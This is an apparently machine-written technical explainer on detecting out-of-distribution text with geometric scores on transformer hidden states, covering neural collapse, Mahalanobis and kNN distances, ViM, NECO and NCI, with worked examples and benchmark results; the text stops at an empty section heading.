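# Detecting unfamiliar text from the class geometry of transformer and language-model representations

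## Unfamiliar text, hidden states and neural collapse

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. For text, the inputs are sentences or documents, and the model is usually a classifier with a fixed set of classes. A detector scores how familiar each input looks, and the system withholds its answer when the score is too low.

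One family of detectors computes that number geometrically. A language model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents a point in space. Training a classifier tends to draw the points of each class together, so a point far from every cluster may represent unfamiliar text. Related detectors measure how much of a vector lies outside the directions that known data occupy, or how long the vector is. The most precise description of the clusters is neural collapse, a pattern that researchers first described in image classifiers.

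A bank's chat assistant needs to detect unfamiliar text because customers do not know which requests it supports. Its classifier assigns each message to one of a list of intents, such as reporting fraud or changing a PIN. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a personal-finance assistant that mistakes an unsupported question for a supported one and returns an unrelated reply. The paper's dataset, CLINC150, contains 22,500 queries for 150 intents and another 1,200 that fit none of them. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, correctly classified 96.2% of the supported test queries when it could decline those below a confidence cut-off, but it caught only 52.3% of the unsupported ones.

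A classifier can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, trained RoBERTa, a later model of BERT's type, on ten banking intents, including "bill balance", and withheld five similar ones, including "bill due". Given a question about the day for paying a water bill, the model chose "bill balance" with a probability of 0.84, even though the researchers had blanked out the words that the two intents most often share. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, because its probabilities cover only the known labels and must add up to one. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, describe the usual remedy as a fallback in which the assistant asks a clarifying question or replies that it does not know. A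 detector is needed to trigger this fallback.

### From text to hidden states

BERT, RoBERTa and today's chat models are all transformers, a type of neural network introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) describes how they process text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each with a vector of 8,192 numbers. The vectors for the text then pass through a stack of layers.

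In each layer, a step called attention lets tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Token $i$ then receives a weighted average of all the values, in which the weight on token $j$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. In this way the vector for "balance" can take up the information that "account" stands nearby. A further step transforms each vector on its own. The vector that a layer produces for a token is a hidden state; papers also call it a representation, an embedding or a feature. The smaller of BERT's two main versions has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

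The original transformer was a translation system with an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Most later models keep only one of the two. In an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, each token can draw on the words on both sides of it. In a decoder, such as the GPT and LLaMA models, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this restriction keeps a model learning to complete "The boy ate the..." from seeing the answer. The decoder enforces it by setting the attention scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

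The difference between encoders and decoders also determines which hidden state represents the whole text. For encoders, researchers commonly use the final hidden state of a special marker that precedes every input. For decoders, *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) uses the hidden state of the last token, the only one that can reflect the entire text.

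Decoders now dominate text generation, but encoders are still used for classification. The smaller version of BERT, an encoder, alone had 90 million downloads in March 2025. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in attention pattern and training objective. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after the decoder received extra encoder-style training. Much of the research on detecting unfamiliar text uses small encoders, so its results do not necessarily carry over to large decoders.

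Training comes in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. Decoders predict the next token, while BERT, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, explain, predicts tokens that the training procedure has hidden, 15% of them in each passage. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. For this, developers add a classification head, a single layer that turns the text's hidden state $h$ into one raw score, or logit, per class:

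$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The second formula, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities. With ten intents, $W$ has only 7,680 weights, while the model below it has about 110 million parameters. Fine-tuning normally adjusts all of them, so it changes the hidden states too. The hidden states are called pretrained features before fine-tuning and fine-tuned features afterward. Devlin and colleagues warned that the marker's vector in BERT is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. Even so, a vector that represents meaning poorly can contain some information about style or source.

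### Two kinds of unfamiliar text

Text is "in-distribution" (ID) relative to the downstream task's dataset, not the pretraining data, as Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) state in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*. RoBERTa's pretraining data, more than 160 gigabytes of English text, may well have included film reviews, but a film review is still out-of-distribution (OOD) for a bank's assistant.

In unseen-class shift, text is unfamiliar because its class was absent from the training data. For example, a banking assistant trained to recognize transfer requests may receive a question about account balances, even though the question's topic, tone and length are all as expected. In domain shift, the text comes from a different source, style or task. For example, a classifier trained to tell good from bad film reviews on IMDB may receive book reviews from GoodReads, which use much the same words of praise but differ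 in nearly everything else.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, formalized the distinction. They split a text's representation into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the label $y$, and background features $\phi_b$, which do not, so that $p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b)$. The kind of shift depends on which part's distribution changes more, though they acknowledged that both often change together in real text. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, called mixed cases "cross-task", for instance when a sentiment classifier receives news stories. Such cases belong with domain shift, since the text comes from another source.

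The literature has no common vocabulary for any of this:

| Work | Unseen-class shift | Domain shift |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | semantic shift | background shift |
| Chen and colleagues | semantic shift | non-semantic shift, cross-task |
| Uppaal and colleagues | same-domain shift | out-of-domain shift |
| Liu and colleagues | near-OOD | far-OOD |
| Zhang and colleagues | in-domain out-of-scope | out-of-domain out-of-scope |

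Two papers use terms for shift in ways that are easy to misread. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) uses "out-of-domain" for new intents put to the same assistant, which is unseen-class shift. Uppaal and colleagues place the pairing of newsgroup posts with film-review sentences under "semantic shift", within their out-of-domain group, although the two sets differ in source and task.

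The same text can change category when the reference data change. Larson and colleagues collected CLINC150's unsupported queries in the same style as the supported ones, so relative to all 150 intents they are close to unseen-class shift, and Chen and colleagues treat them that way. Zhang and colleagues instead kept only the intents of a single domain, such as banking, as ID data. They checked 100 of the unsupported queries and found that only four were related to banking, so for that narrower assistant the queries amount to domain shift.

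### Scoring a detector

Nearly every experiment uses two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

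Suppose a detector rates ten queries for familiarity. The five ID queries score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and the five OOD queries score 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The ID query scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible ID-OOD pairs, so AUROC is 0.92. Accepting at least 95% of the ID queries means accepting all five, so the threshold must be 3. The OOD queries that scored 5 and 4 also pass, so FPR95 is 40%. Both measures fall short of perfect only because of the ID query that scored 3. If it had scored 5.5, AUROC would be 1 and FPR95 would be zero. FPR95 is the harsher measure in this respect because it depends on the least typical of the familiar inputs.

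Some papers reverse the second measure. Arora and colleagues use a version they call FAR95, which is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the ten queries above, FAR95 is 20%. The gap between the two versions can be much larger in practice. For a detector built from five training examples per intent, Talur and colleagues got 75.4% with the usual definition and 38.0% with the reversed one. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only when the definitions match.

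### Softmax confidence and energy

Some simpler alternatives to geometric detectors use only the classifier's output. Softmax confidence, or maximum softmax probability, is the largest of the class probabilities, $\max_k p_k$. The energy score is $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, in the sign convention where higher means more familiar. With two classes, the logits (10, 8) and (2, 0) both give a confidence of 0.88, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, but their energy scores are 10.1 and 2.1. If unfamiliar text tends to produce low logits for every class, the energy score can therefore detect it when softmax confidence cannot. Both scores can also be computed for a decoder without a classification head, as Liu and colleagues did using its logits for the first token of each class name.

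Overconfidence after fine-tuning is a well-known weakness of these scores, but confidence has a limit that better calibration would not remove. By Bayes' rule, and with the two sets of features independent as Arora and colleagues assume,

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The background term is the same for every label and cancels. Even an ideal classifier's confidence would ignore a pure domain shift.

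Their experiments largely support this. With film-review sentences as ID data and Yelp business reviews as OOD, RoBERTa's softmax confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.575, while a score based on how well a language model, GPT-2, predicted the text reached 0.987. On unseen news categories, confidence did better, with 0.789 against 0.602 for GPT-2.

It is less clear that a system should reject the Yelp reviews. RoBERTa classified 94.4% of them correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% in its own domain, so its confidence was justified. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the model may be a better response to such shifts than detecting them. Chen and colleagues reply that accuracy tends to drop under domain shift, and that refusing is the prudent choice where errors have serious consequences. Both have a point, because although accuracy held up on the Yelp reviews, it fell by 22.6 points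 for one pair of inference datasets in the 2021 experiments. A good domain-shift detector finds text from other domains, but the classifier will fail on only some of that text.

### Neural collapse

Geometric scores use the hidden state that enters the classification head. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this vector in image classifiers in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training the networks after they made almost no errors on the training images, and found four regularities that grew stronger as training continued.

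Let $h_{i,k}$ be the vector for training example $i$ of class $k$, with $K$ classes of equal size. Let $\mu_k$ be the mean of class $k$ and $\mu_G$ the mean of all the vectors. The first property is variability collapse: the examples of each class shrink towards their class mean, so the average spread within classes vanishes,

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,k}\,(h_{i,k}-\mu_k)(h_{i,k}-\mu_k)^\top \to 0.$$

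The class means also arrange themselves symmetrically. Measured from the overall mean, they become equally long and equally far apart in angle:

$$\|\mu_k-\mu_G\| - \|\mu_j-\mu_G\| \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_k-\mu_G,\ \mu_j-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad (j \neq k).$$

This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. With two classes the means point in opposite directions, with three they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. This is the widest equal spread possible. If $K$ vectors of length one all have pairwise cosine $c$, their sum has squared length $K + K(K-1)c$, which cannot be negative, so $c$ is at least $-1/(K-1)$. At that limit the vectors add up to zero and span only $K-1$ dimensions. The means of ten intents would then span a nine-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768-dimensional space. With 150 intents the cosine is about -0.007, so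 the means are almost at right angles to each other.

The third property, self-duality, ties the classification head to the means. If $M$ is the matrix whose columns are the centred class means, then up to scale the head's weights become the same set of vectors:

$$\frac{W^\top}{\|W\|_F} - \frac{M}{\|M\|_F} \to 0,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Finally, the network's decision reduces to choosing the nearest class mean:

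$$\arg\max_k\,(w_k \cdot h + b_k) \to \arg\min_k \|h-\mu_k\|.$$

Real networks only approach these limits, so researchers need a measure of how close they get. The review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) gives the usual measure for the first property, $\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, where $\Sigma_B$ is the spread of the class means and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, used because $\Sigma_B$ has no inverse. The measure divides by the spread between classes because a network could make $\Sigma_W$ small just by shrinking every vector.

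Papyan and colleagues found neural collapse across seven image datasets and three network designs. This is broad evidence for image classifiers, but it concerns training examples from known classes and doesn't determine how a network will represent inputs of an unknown kind. They also trained their networks for far longer than is normal for text, making 300 or 350 passes through the data, whereas Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three passes on a standard set of language tasks. Whether text classifiers come close to collapse therefore needs to be measured.

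## How distance, residual and norm scores are computed on text

Developers can add a geometric detector to a trained classifier without retraining it. They pick a layer, reduce each text to one vector from that layer, and record where the vectors of known texts lie. For each new text, the detector computes a score from its vector and compares the score with a threshold. Several of the formulas come from research on images, and some rely on properties that text models lack.

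### From a text to one vector

Most detectors use the last layer, because its output feeds the classification head. But on one pair of datasets, *VI-OOD* (Zhan, Liu and Wu, 2024) reports better detection from the middle layers of a fine-tuned RoBERTa than from the last.

A layer produces one vector for every token, and pooling reduces these to a single vector for the text. Pooling usually takes the opening marker's vector in an encoder and the last non-padding token's vector in a decoder. Padding tokens are blanks that software adds to shorter texts when it processes several at once. A detector can also average the vectors of all $n$ tokens in the text, $h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j h_j$.

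The choice of pooling affects detection. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the film-review sentences of SST-2 and used Mahalanobis distance to detect newsgroup posts. Replacing the marker's vector with the average over all tokens of the last layer raised AUROC from 0.905 to 0.932, and averaging over all the layers as well brought it close to 1. The gain from averaging tokens alone was much smaller across four ID datasets, from 0.967 to 0.970, and AUROC fell on one of them. Averaging seems to preserve information that the marker's vector has lost. A simple classifier could predict a sentence's length 61.7% of the time from the averaged vector, against 48.6% from the marker's vector. Sentence length can reveal that a text comes from another source, even though it doesn't help tell good reviews from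 bad ones.

### Reference statistics and the threshold

With one vector per text, the next step is to summarise the ID data. If class $k$ has $n_k$ examples and there are $n$ in total, the class means and the shared covariance matrix are

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i h_{i,k}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k\sum_i (h_{i,k}-\mu_k)(h_{i,k}-\mu_k)^\top.$$

When classes are of equal size, $\Sigma$ equals the within-class spread $\Sigma_W$ in neural collapse. The classes share one matrix because each has too few examples to estimate its own. CLINC150, for instance, has about 100 training queries per intent. Computing the class means requires labels, even for a pretrained model that has never trained on them.

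Developers set the threshold by scoring held-out ID texts and choosing a value that lets a given share of them pass, usually 95%. This requires no unfamiliar text, but it needs a fair number of familiar texts. With 200 held-out texts, only ten fall beyond a 95% threshold, so its position is uncertain. The texts must also be new to the model, because training examples tend to lie closer to their class means than other texts of the same class. A threshold based on training examples would therefore reject too many genuine requests.

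### Distances to known data

The simplest scores measure how far a vector is from the nearest class mean, or how closely it points in the same direction as one:

$$s_{\text{Euc}}(h) = \min_k \|h-\mu_k\|, \qquad s_{\cos}(h) = \max_k \frac{h\cdot\mu_k}{\|h\|\,\|\mu_k\|}.$$

A high Euclidean distance indicates unfamiliar text, while a high cosine similarity indicates familiar text. Papers often reverse the sign of a score so that high values always mean the same thing, and this sometimes introduces errors. For example, the Mahalanobis formula that Uppaal and colleagues print needs a minus sign to match their decision rule.

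A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score uses individual training examples in place of class means. It rescales every vector to length one, $\hat h = h/\|h\|$, and measures the distance to the $m$-th nearest training vector:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(h) = \|\hat h - \hat h_{(m)}\|.$$

For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so this score ranks texts by their cosine with the $m$-th most similar training example. It makes no assumption about the shape of a class. If one intent forms two separate clumps, its mean falls in the empty space between them, but a text in either clump still has near neighbours. However, the detector has to store every training vector.

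Mahalanobis distance keeps the class means but takes the spread of the data into account:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(h) = \min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k).$$

This squared distance measures each direction in units of the ID data's standard deviation along it. A deviation of 1 adds 1 to the score where the standard deviation is 1, and 100 where it is 0.1. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the squared Euclidean distance. Podolskiy and colleagues adopted the score from Lee and colleagues' 2018 paper on images. In Podolskiy and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned RoBERTa, Euclidean distance did far worse than every version of Mahalanobis distance.

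The choice between Mahalanobis and kNN can matter much less. Lin and Gu (2023, *FLatS*) compared the two on four intent datasets with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, using the tenth nearest neighbour for kNN. The AUROCs differed by at most about 0.001 on each dataset.

Lin and Gu also raise an objection to both. If each class follows a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, a small Mahalanobis distance means a high density of ID data at that point, and a small kNN distance means much the same. Neither score contains any information about where OOD texts lie, which amounts to assuming that they are equally likely everywhere. Suppose that ID data follow a normal distribution around zero with variance 1, and OOD data one with variance 0.01. Zero is then the likeliest value for an ID input, yet an input at zero is ten times as likely under the OOD distribution. Their remedy is to subtract a second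 distance, to an outside collection of text:

$$s_{\text{FLatS}}(h) = s_{\text{kNN}}(h;\,\text{ID data}) - \alpha\, s_{\text{kNN}}(h;\,\text{Wikipedia}).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average FPR95 on the four datasets was 14.9%, compared with 17.4% for plain kNN, even though Wikipedia articles are not much like the requests in those datasets.

### Principal components and residuals

A covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions $q_1, \dots, q_d$, its principal components, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. Ordered from largest to smallest, the variances of the data along them are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. Since $\Sigma^{-1} = \sum_i q_iq_i^\top/\lambda_i$, Mahalanobis distance splits into one term per direction:

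$$s_{\text{Maha}}(h) = \min_k \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\big(q_i\cdot(h-\mu_k)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The last terms have the greatest weight because $\lambda_i$ is smallest there, so a small deviation in a direction along which known texts barely vary can make a text score as very unfamiliar.

Podolskiy and colleagues test two modifications that Kamoi and Kobayashi introduced in 2020. The marginal version measures distance from the overall mean $\mu_G$ instead of the class means:

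$$s_{\text{marg}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\big(q_i\cdot(h-\mu_G)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Here $q_i$ and $\lambda_i$ describe the spread of all the ID data around $\mu_G$. This version works without labels, but it treats the space between the classes as familiar.

The partial version omits the first $N$ components and sums only over $i > N$, with $N$ about equal to the number of classes. It omits them because, if every vector is close to its class mean, the ID data vary mainly in the $K-1$ dimensions that the $K$ means span, so any sizeable component outside them is suspicious. In a fine-tuned RoBERTa, CLINC150's unsupported queries stood out mainly after the 150th component.

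Combining the two modifications gives a subspace residual, a measure of the part of the vector outside the main directions of the ID data. The usual residual leaves out the division by $\lambda_i$:

$$\|r(h)\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i>D} \big(q_i\cdot(h-o)\big)^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of main directions and $o$ is the point from which the detector measures. Without the division, a deviation of a given size counts equally in every leftover direction.

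### ViM, NECO, NCI and vector length

Three newer scores combine residuals, angles and lengths with information from the classification head. All three come from work on image classifiers.

ViM, or virtual-logit matching, addresses the information that the head discards. With ten classes, the head reduces 768 numbers to ten logits. A change to $h$ that is perpendicular to all ten weight vectors leaves every logit as it was, so neither softmax confidence nor the energy score can register it. A residual can register it, but contains no information about which class the input resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, therefore combine the two kinds of information in four steps:

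1. Move the origin to $o = -W^{+}b$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the head's weights. Measured from there, the logits need no bias term.
2. Find the $D$ main directions of the training vectors from this origin, and compute the residual $r(h)$.
3. Multiply the residual's length by a constant $\alpha$, the average largest logit on the training data divided by the average residual length.
4. Treat the result as the logit of an imaginary extra class, and use the softmax probability of that class as the score.

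The resulting ranking is the same as that of

$$s_{\text{ViM}}(h) = \alpha\|r(h)\| - \log\sum_k e^{z_k},$$

which is the scaled residual minus the energy score. For one ImageNet classifier, ViM's average AUROC on four OOD datasets was 0.909, against 0.866 for the best alternative.

NECO uses the share of a vector's length that lies within the main directions. If $P$ projects a vector onto the first principal components of the ID data, the score is

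$$s_{\text{NECO}}(h) = \frac{\|Ph\|}{\|h\|},$$

and a low value signals unfamiliar input. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, chose it after observing that the average vector of OOD images became nearly perpendicular to the class means as training went on. Doubling a vector leaves the ratio unchanged. For vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, they found that the ratio needed calibrating and multiplied it by the largest logit. This version had an average FPR95 of 27.5% on five OOD datasets for an ImageNet transformer, about two points better than ViM.

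NCI, the neural-collapse-inspired detector of Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, follows from self-duality. If vectors shrink to their class means and the head's weights align with those means, then a familiar vector, measured from the overall mean, should point along the weight vector $w_c$ of its predicted class. The score adds a term for length:

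$$s_{\text{NCI}}(h) = \cos(w_c,\,h-\mu_G)\,\|w_c\| + \alpha\|h\|_1,$$

where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Liu and Qin use an angle because a distance to $w_c$ would require a scaling factor that is hard to estimate before training has converged. They choose $\alpha$ by testing the detector on images of random pixels, for which text has no standard counterpart. For generated tokens, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, keep the angle and drop the length term.

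The plain norm score is $\|h\|$, and short vectors count as unfamiliar. Liu and Qin justify this score geometrically. They argue that the class means can spread out into a simplex ETF only if they lie some way from the origin, so training pushes ID vectors outward but does not do the same to other inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes and represents each text as a vector of three numbers. The class means are $(4,0,0)$ and $(0,4,0)$, and the shared covariance is $\operatorname{diag}(1, 1, 0.01)$, so known texts within each class vary much more in the first two directions than in the third. The head's weight vectors are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, with no bias.

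Point $A = (4,0,1)$ differs from the first class mean only by 1 in the third direction. Its Euclidean distance is 1, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is $1^2/0.01 = 100$. Point $B = (2,2,0)$ lies halfway between the classes. Its Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.83$, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is $4/1 + 4/1 = 8$. The main directions are the first two, so the residual is 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$.

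The last column of the table shows which points a detector would reject if its threshold accepted 95% of ID texts, assuming each class follows a normal distribution.

| Score | A | B | Less familiar | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1 | 2.83 | B | B |
| Cosine with nearest mean | 0.97 | 0.71 | B | B |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 8 | A | both |
| Marginal Mahalanobis distance | 100.9 | 0 | A | A |
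| Residual | 1 | 0 | A | A |
| ViM | 46 | -2.7 | A | A |
| NECO | 0.97 | 1 | A | A |
| NECO times largest logit | 3.88 | 2 | B | B |
| Vector length | 4.12 | 2.83 | B | neither |

Mahalanobis distance is the only score that rejects both points, though $B$ is just over the threshold of about 7.8. The marginal version rates $B$ as familiar as possible because $B$ coincides with the overall mean. NCI's angle is undefined at $B$ for the same reason. Multiplying NECO by the largest logit, the adjustment for vision transformers, reverses its ranking of the two points. Vector length ranks $B$ as the less familiar point but still accepts it, because about one in ten ID texts has a shorter vector.

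*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses points like $A$. It argues that differences between classes dominate ordinary distances in image classifiers and hide small but informative residuals. Its method computes one kNN distance within the main directions and another outside them, then expresses each in standard deviations of the ID scores before adding them. $A$'s residual is very large on this scale, because the third coordinate of known texts has a standard deviation of only 0.1. With a classifier for 100 kinds of everyday image, the method cut FPR95 on handwritten digits from 31.3% to 2.3%. On seven OOD datasets for ImageNet, the average fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and on one of them FPR95 rose by almost ten points. Data from real text are needed to tell whether $A$ or $B$ is the more realistic picture of unfamiliar text.

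### Estimating a covariance from few examples

The example takes the covariance as known, but in practice it has to be estimated from data. A symmetric 768 by 768 matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and the matrix for the 8,192-dimensional vectors of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has over 33 million.

Suppose a bank has ten intents with 30 examples each. After subtracting the class means, the 300 vectors span at most 290 dimensions. The estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 478 of the 768 directions, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

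More data makes the inverse possible but not immediately reliable. On the examples that went into $\Sigma$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the correct class mean always averages exactly $d$, because the average equals $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma)$. For new texts from the same normal distribution, and ignoring errors in the class means, the expected value is

$$\frac{d\,n}{n-d-1}.$$

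With $d = 768$ and a covariance estimated from 1,500 examples, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of new familiar text is about 1,576, twice the average for those examples. A threshold based on the examples' own distances would therefore reject nearly all new text, familiar or not. With 15,000 examples, the average for new familiar text falls to about 810. Setting the threshold on held-out data corrects the threshold but not the ranking of texts, because some estimated variances are far too small by chance and the formula gives those directions the greatest weight.

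One partial remedy is a pseudo-inverse, which gives zero weight to directions with no estimated variance. This makes the inversion possible but discards the directions on which residual scores depend. Another is shrinkage, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every variance and uses $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, point out that this caps the weight of any direction at $1/\lambda$. The cap can change which point ranks as more unfamiliar. In the worked example, $\lambda = 0.2$ lowers $A$'s distance from 100 to 4.8 and $B$'s from 8 to 6.7, and any $\lambda$ above 0.13 ranks $B$ as more unfamiliar than $A$.

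Estimating fewer quantities also helps. The marginal version still needs a full covariance matrix, but only one mean instead of 150, and it lost less accuracy than the standard version when Podolskiy and colleagues reduced the training data for CLINC150.

### What limits vector length in text models

In many image classifiers, the vector that enters the head can have any length. Standard implementations of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers first pass the marker's vector through an extra layer that ends in a tanh function, which maps each number into the range from -1 to 1. A vector of 768 such numbers cannot be longer than $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. If training pushes most of the numbers close to -1 or 1, all vectors have lengths near this limit, whatever the text. Detectors can use the vector from before or after the tanh layer, and papers that mention only "the last layer" leave it unclear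 which vector was used.

Reading the vector before the tanh layer does not restore the information, because transformers normalise their hidden states. BERT subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every vector a length of 27.7. It then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. This makes the lengths differ again, but only because the vectors point in different directions. The Llama models normalise in a similar way, but without subtracting the average or adding a constant.

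When token vectors are averaged, the average vector's length also reflects how much they resemble one another. If the token vectors have similar lengths, their average is long when they point the same way and short when they do not. Liu and Qin's argument about class means concerns a different quantity, and there is no obvious reason why this one should be smaller for unfamiliar text.

### Direct tests on text

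Few researchers have tested the newer scores on text. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) compares ViM and seven other methods on fine-tuned RoBERTa models, averaging results over five training runs. Tests of NECO or plain vector length on text classifiers are hard to find. The benchmark's GradNorm score measures the length of a gradient in the classification head, not the length of a hidden state. The benchmark does not include a Mahalanobis score.

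The table gives AUROCs from the benchmark, averaged where a row covers several pairs of datasets.

| Training data | OOD data | Softmax confidence | kNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Headlines from unseen categories | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| News headlines | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| News headlines | Full reviews (IMDB, Yelp) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Newsgroup posts on one subject | Posts on other subjects | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
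| Full reviews (IMDB or Yelp) | Reviews from other sources | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Full reviews (IMDB, Yelp) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

ViM performed best on all six pairs of newsgroup subjects, where the OOD posts come from unseen classes in the same collection. It did worst relative to kNN when the model was trained on short texts and tested on long ones. The headlines and the SST-2 sentences average about ten words, compared with 133 for Yelp reviews and 231 for IMDB reviews. Baran and colleagues suggest this difference in length is the likely cause.

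The residual seems to cause the problem for the model trained on headlines. The energy score alone reached 0.996 on IMDB and 0.986 on Yelp, and ViM differs from it only by the residual term. Long reviews must therefore have had residuals small enough for ViM to score them as familiar text. The benchmark used the settings recommended in the original image papers, including the number of main directions $D$, so a different $D$ might have avoided the problem.

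Neither score detected scrambled text well. When Baran and colleagues built fake headlines from randomly drawn words of the known news categories, kNN reached an AUROC of only 0.676 and ViM 0.607. The vectors of these fake headlines apparently lay close to those of real ones, so scores that use only a vector's position could not separate them well.

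## What collapse predicts for each score

Neural collapse describes only training examples, so predicting how well a score detects unfamiliar text requires an assumption about where the classifier places that text, and different assumptions lead to opposite predictions. Liu and Qin start from the observation that unfamiliar images tend to fall outside the clusters, but none of the four properties of neural collapse guarantees this.

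### The ratio of two deviations

Take a single direction in the space of hidden states. Suppose ID texts deviate from their class mean along it with a standard deviation of $s$, and an OOD text deviates from the nearest class mean by $d$. By the definition of Mahalanobis distance, this direction adds

$$\frac{d^2}{s^2}$$

to the OOD text's squared distance, compared with an average of 1 for ID texts. Collapse shrinks $s$, which raises the ratio. But training changes how the network processes every text, so it can shrink $d$ as well.

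Suppose $s$ is 1 and $d$ is 3 before training, which gives a signal of 9. Training then reduces $s$ to 0.1. If $d$ falls only to 1, the signal rises to 100. If $d$ falls to 0.2, the signal drops to 4, and the text is harder to detect than before. The signal is unchanged if $d$ falls to 0.3, so collapse helps only if $d$ shrinks by a smaller factor than $s$.

A real detector adds up hundreds of directions, and ordinary variation in the others can hide a small signal in one. With 768 independent, normally distributed directions, the squared distance of ID texts averages 768, and a threshold that accepts 95% of them is about 834. An OOD text that is unusual in only one direction exceeds this threshold about 80% of the time if its signal is 100, 7% if it is 9, and between 5% and 6% if it is 4, compared with 5% for ID texts.

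Peng and colleagues prove that detection errors vanish as collapse proceeds, but they assume the favourable case, in which the gap between the average ID and OOD scores stays above a fixed value $\Delta$ while the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ID scores goes to zero. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average, then caps the rate of false alarms at $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. The proof doesn't bound the rate of missed OOD inputs. Doing so would require a further assumption about how widely OOD scores vary.

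At exact collapse, the within-class covariance is the zero matrix, which has no inverse, so Mahalanobis distance is undefined. The pseudo-inverse of a zero matrix is also zero, so a detector that uses it gives every text a score of 0. With shrinkage, the score becomes squared Euclidean distance divided by a constant. Useful predictions therefore concern networks that are approaching collapse but have not reached it.

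### How far the spread should fall

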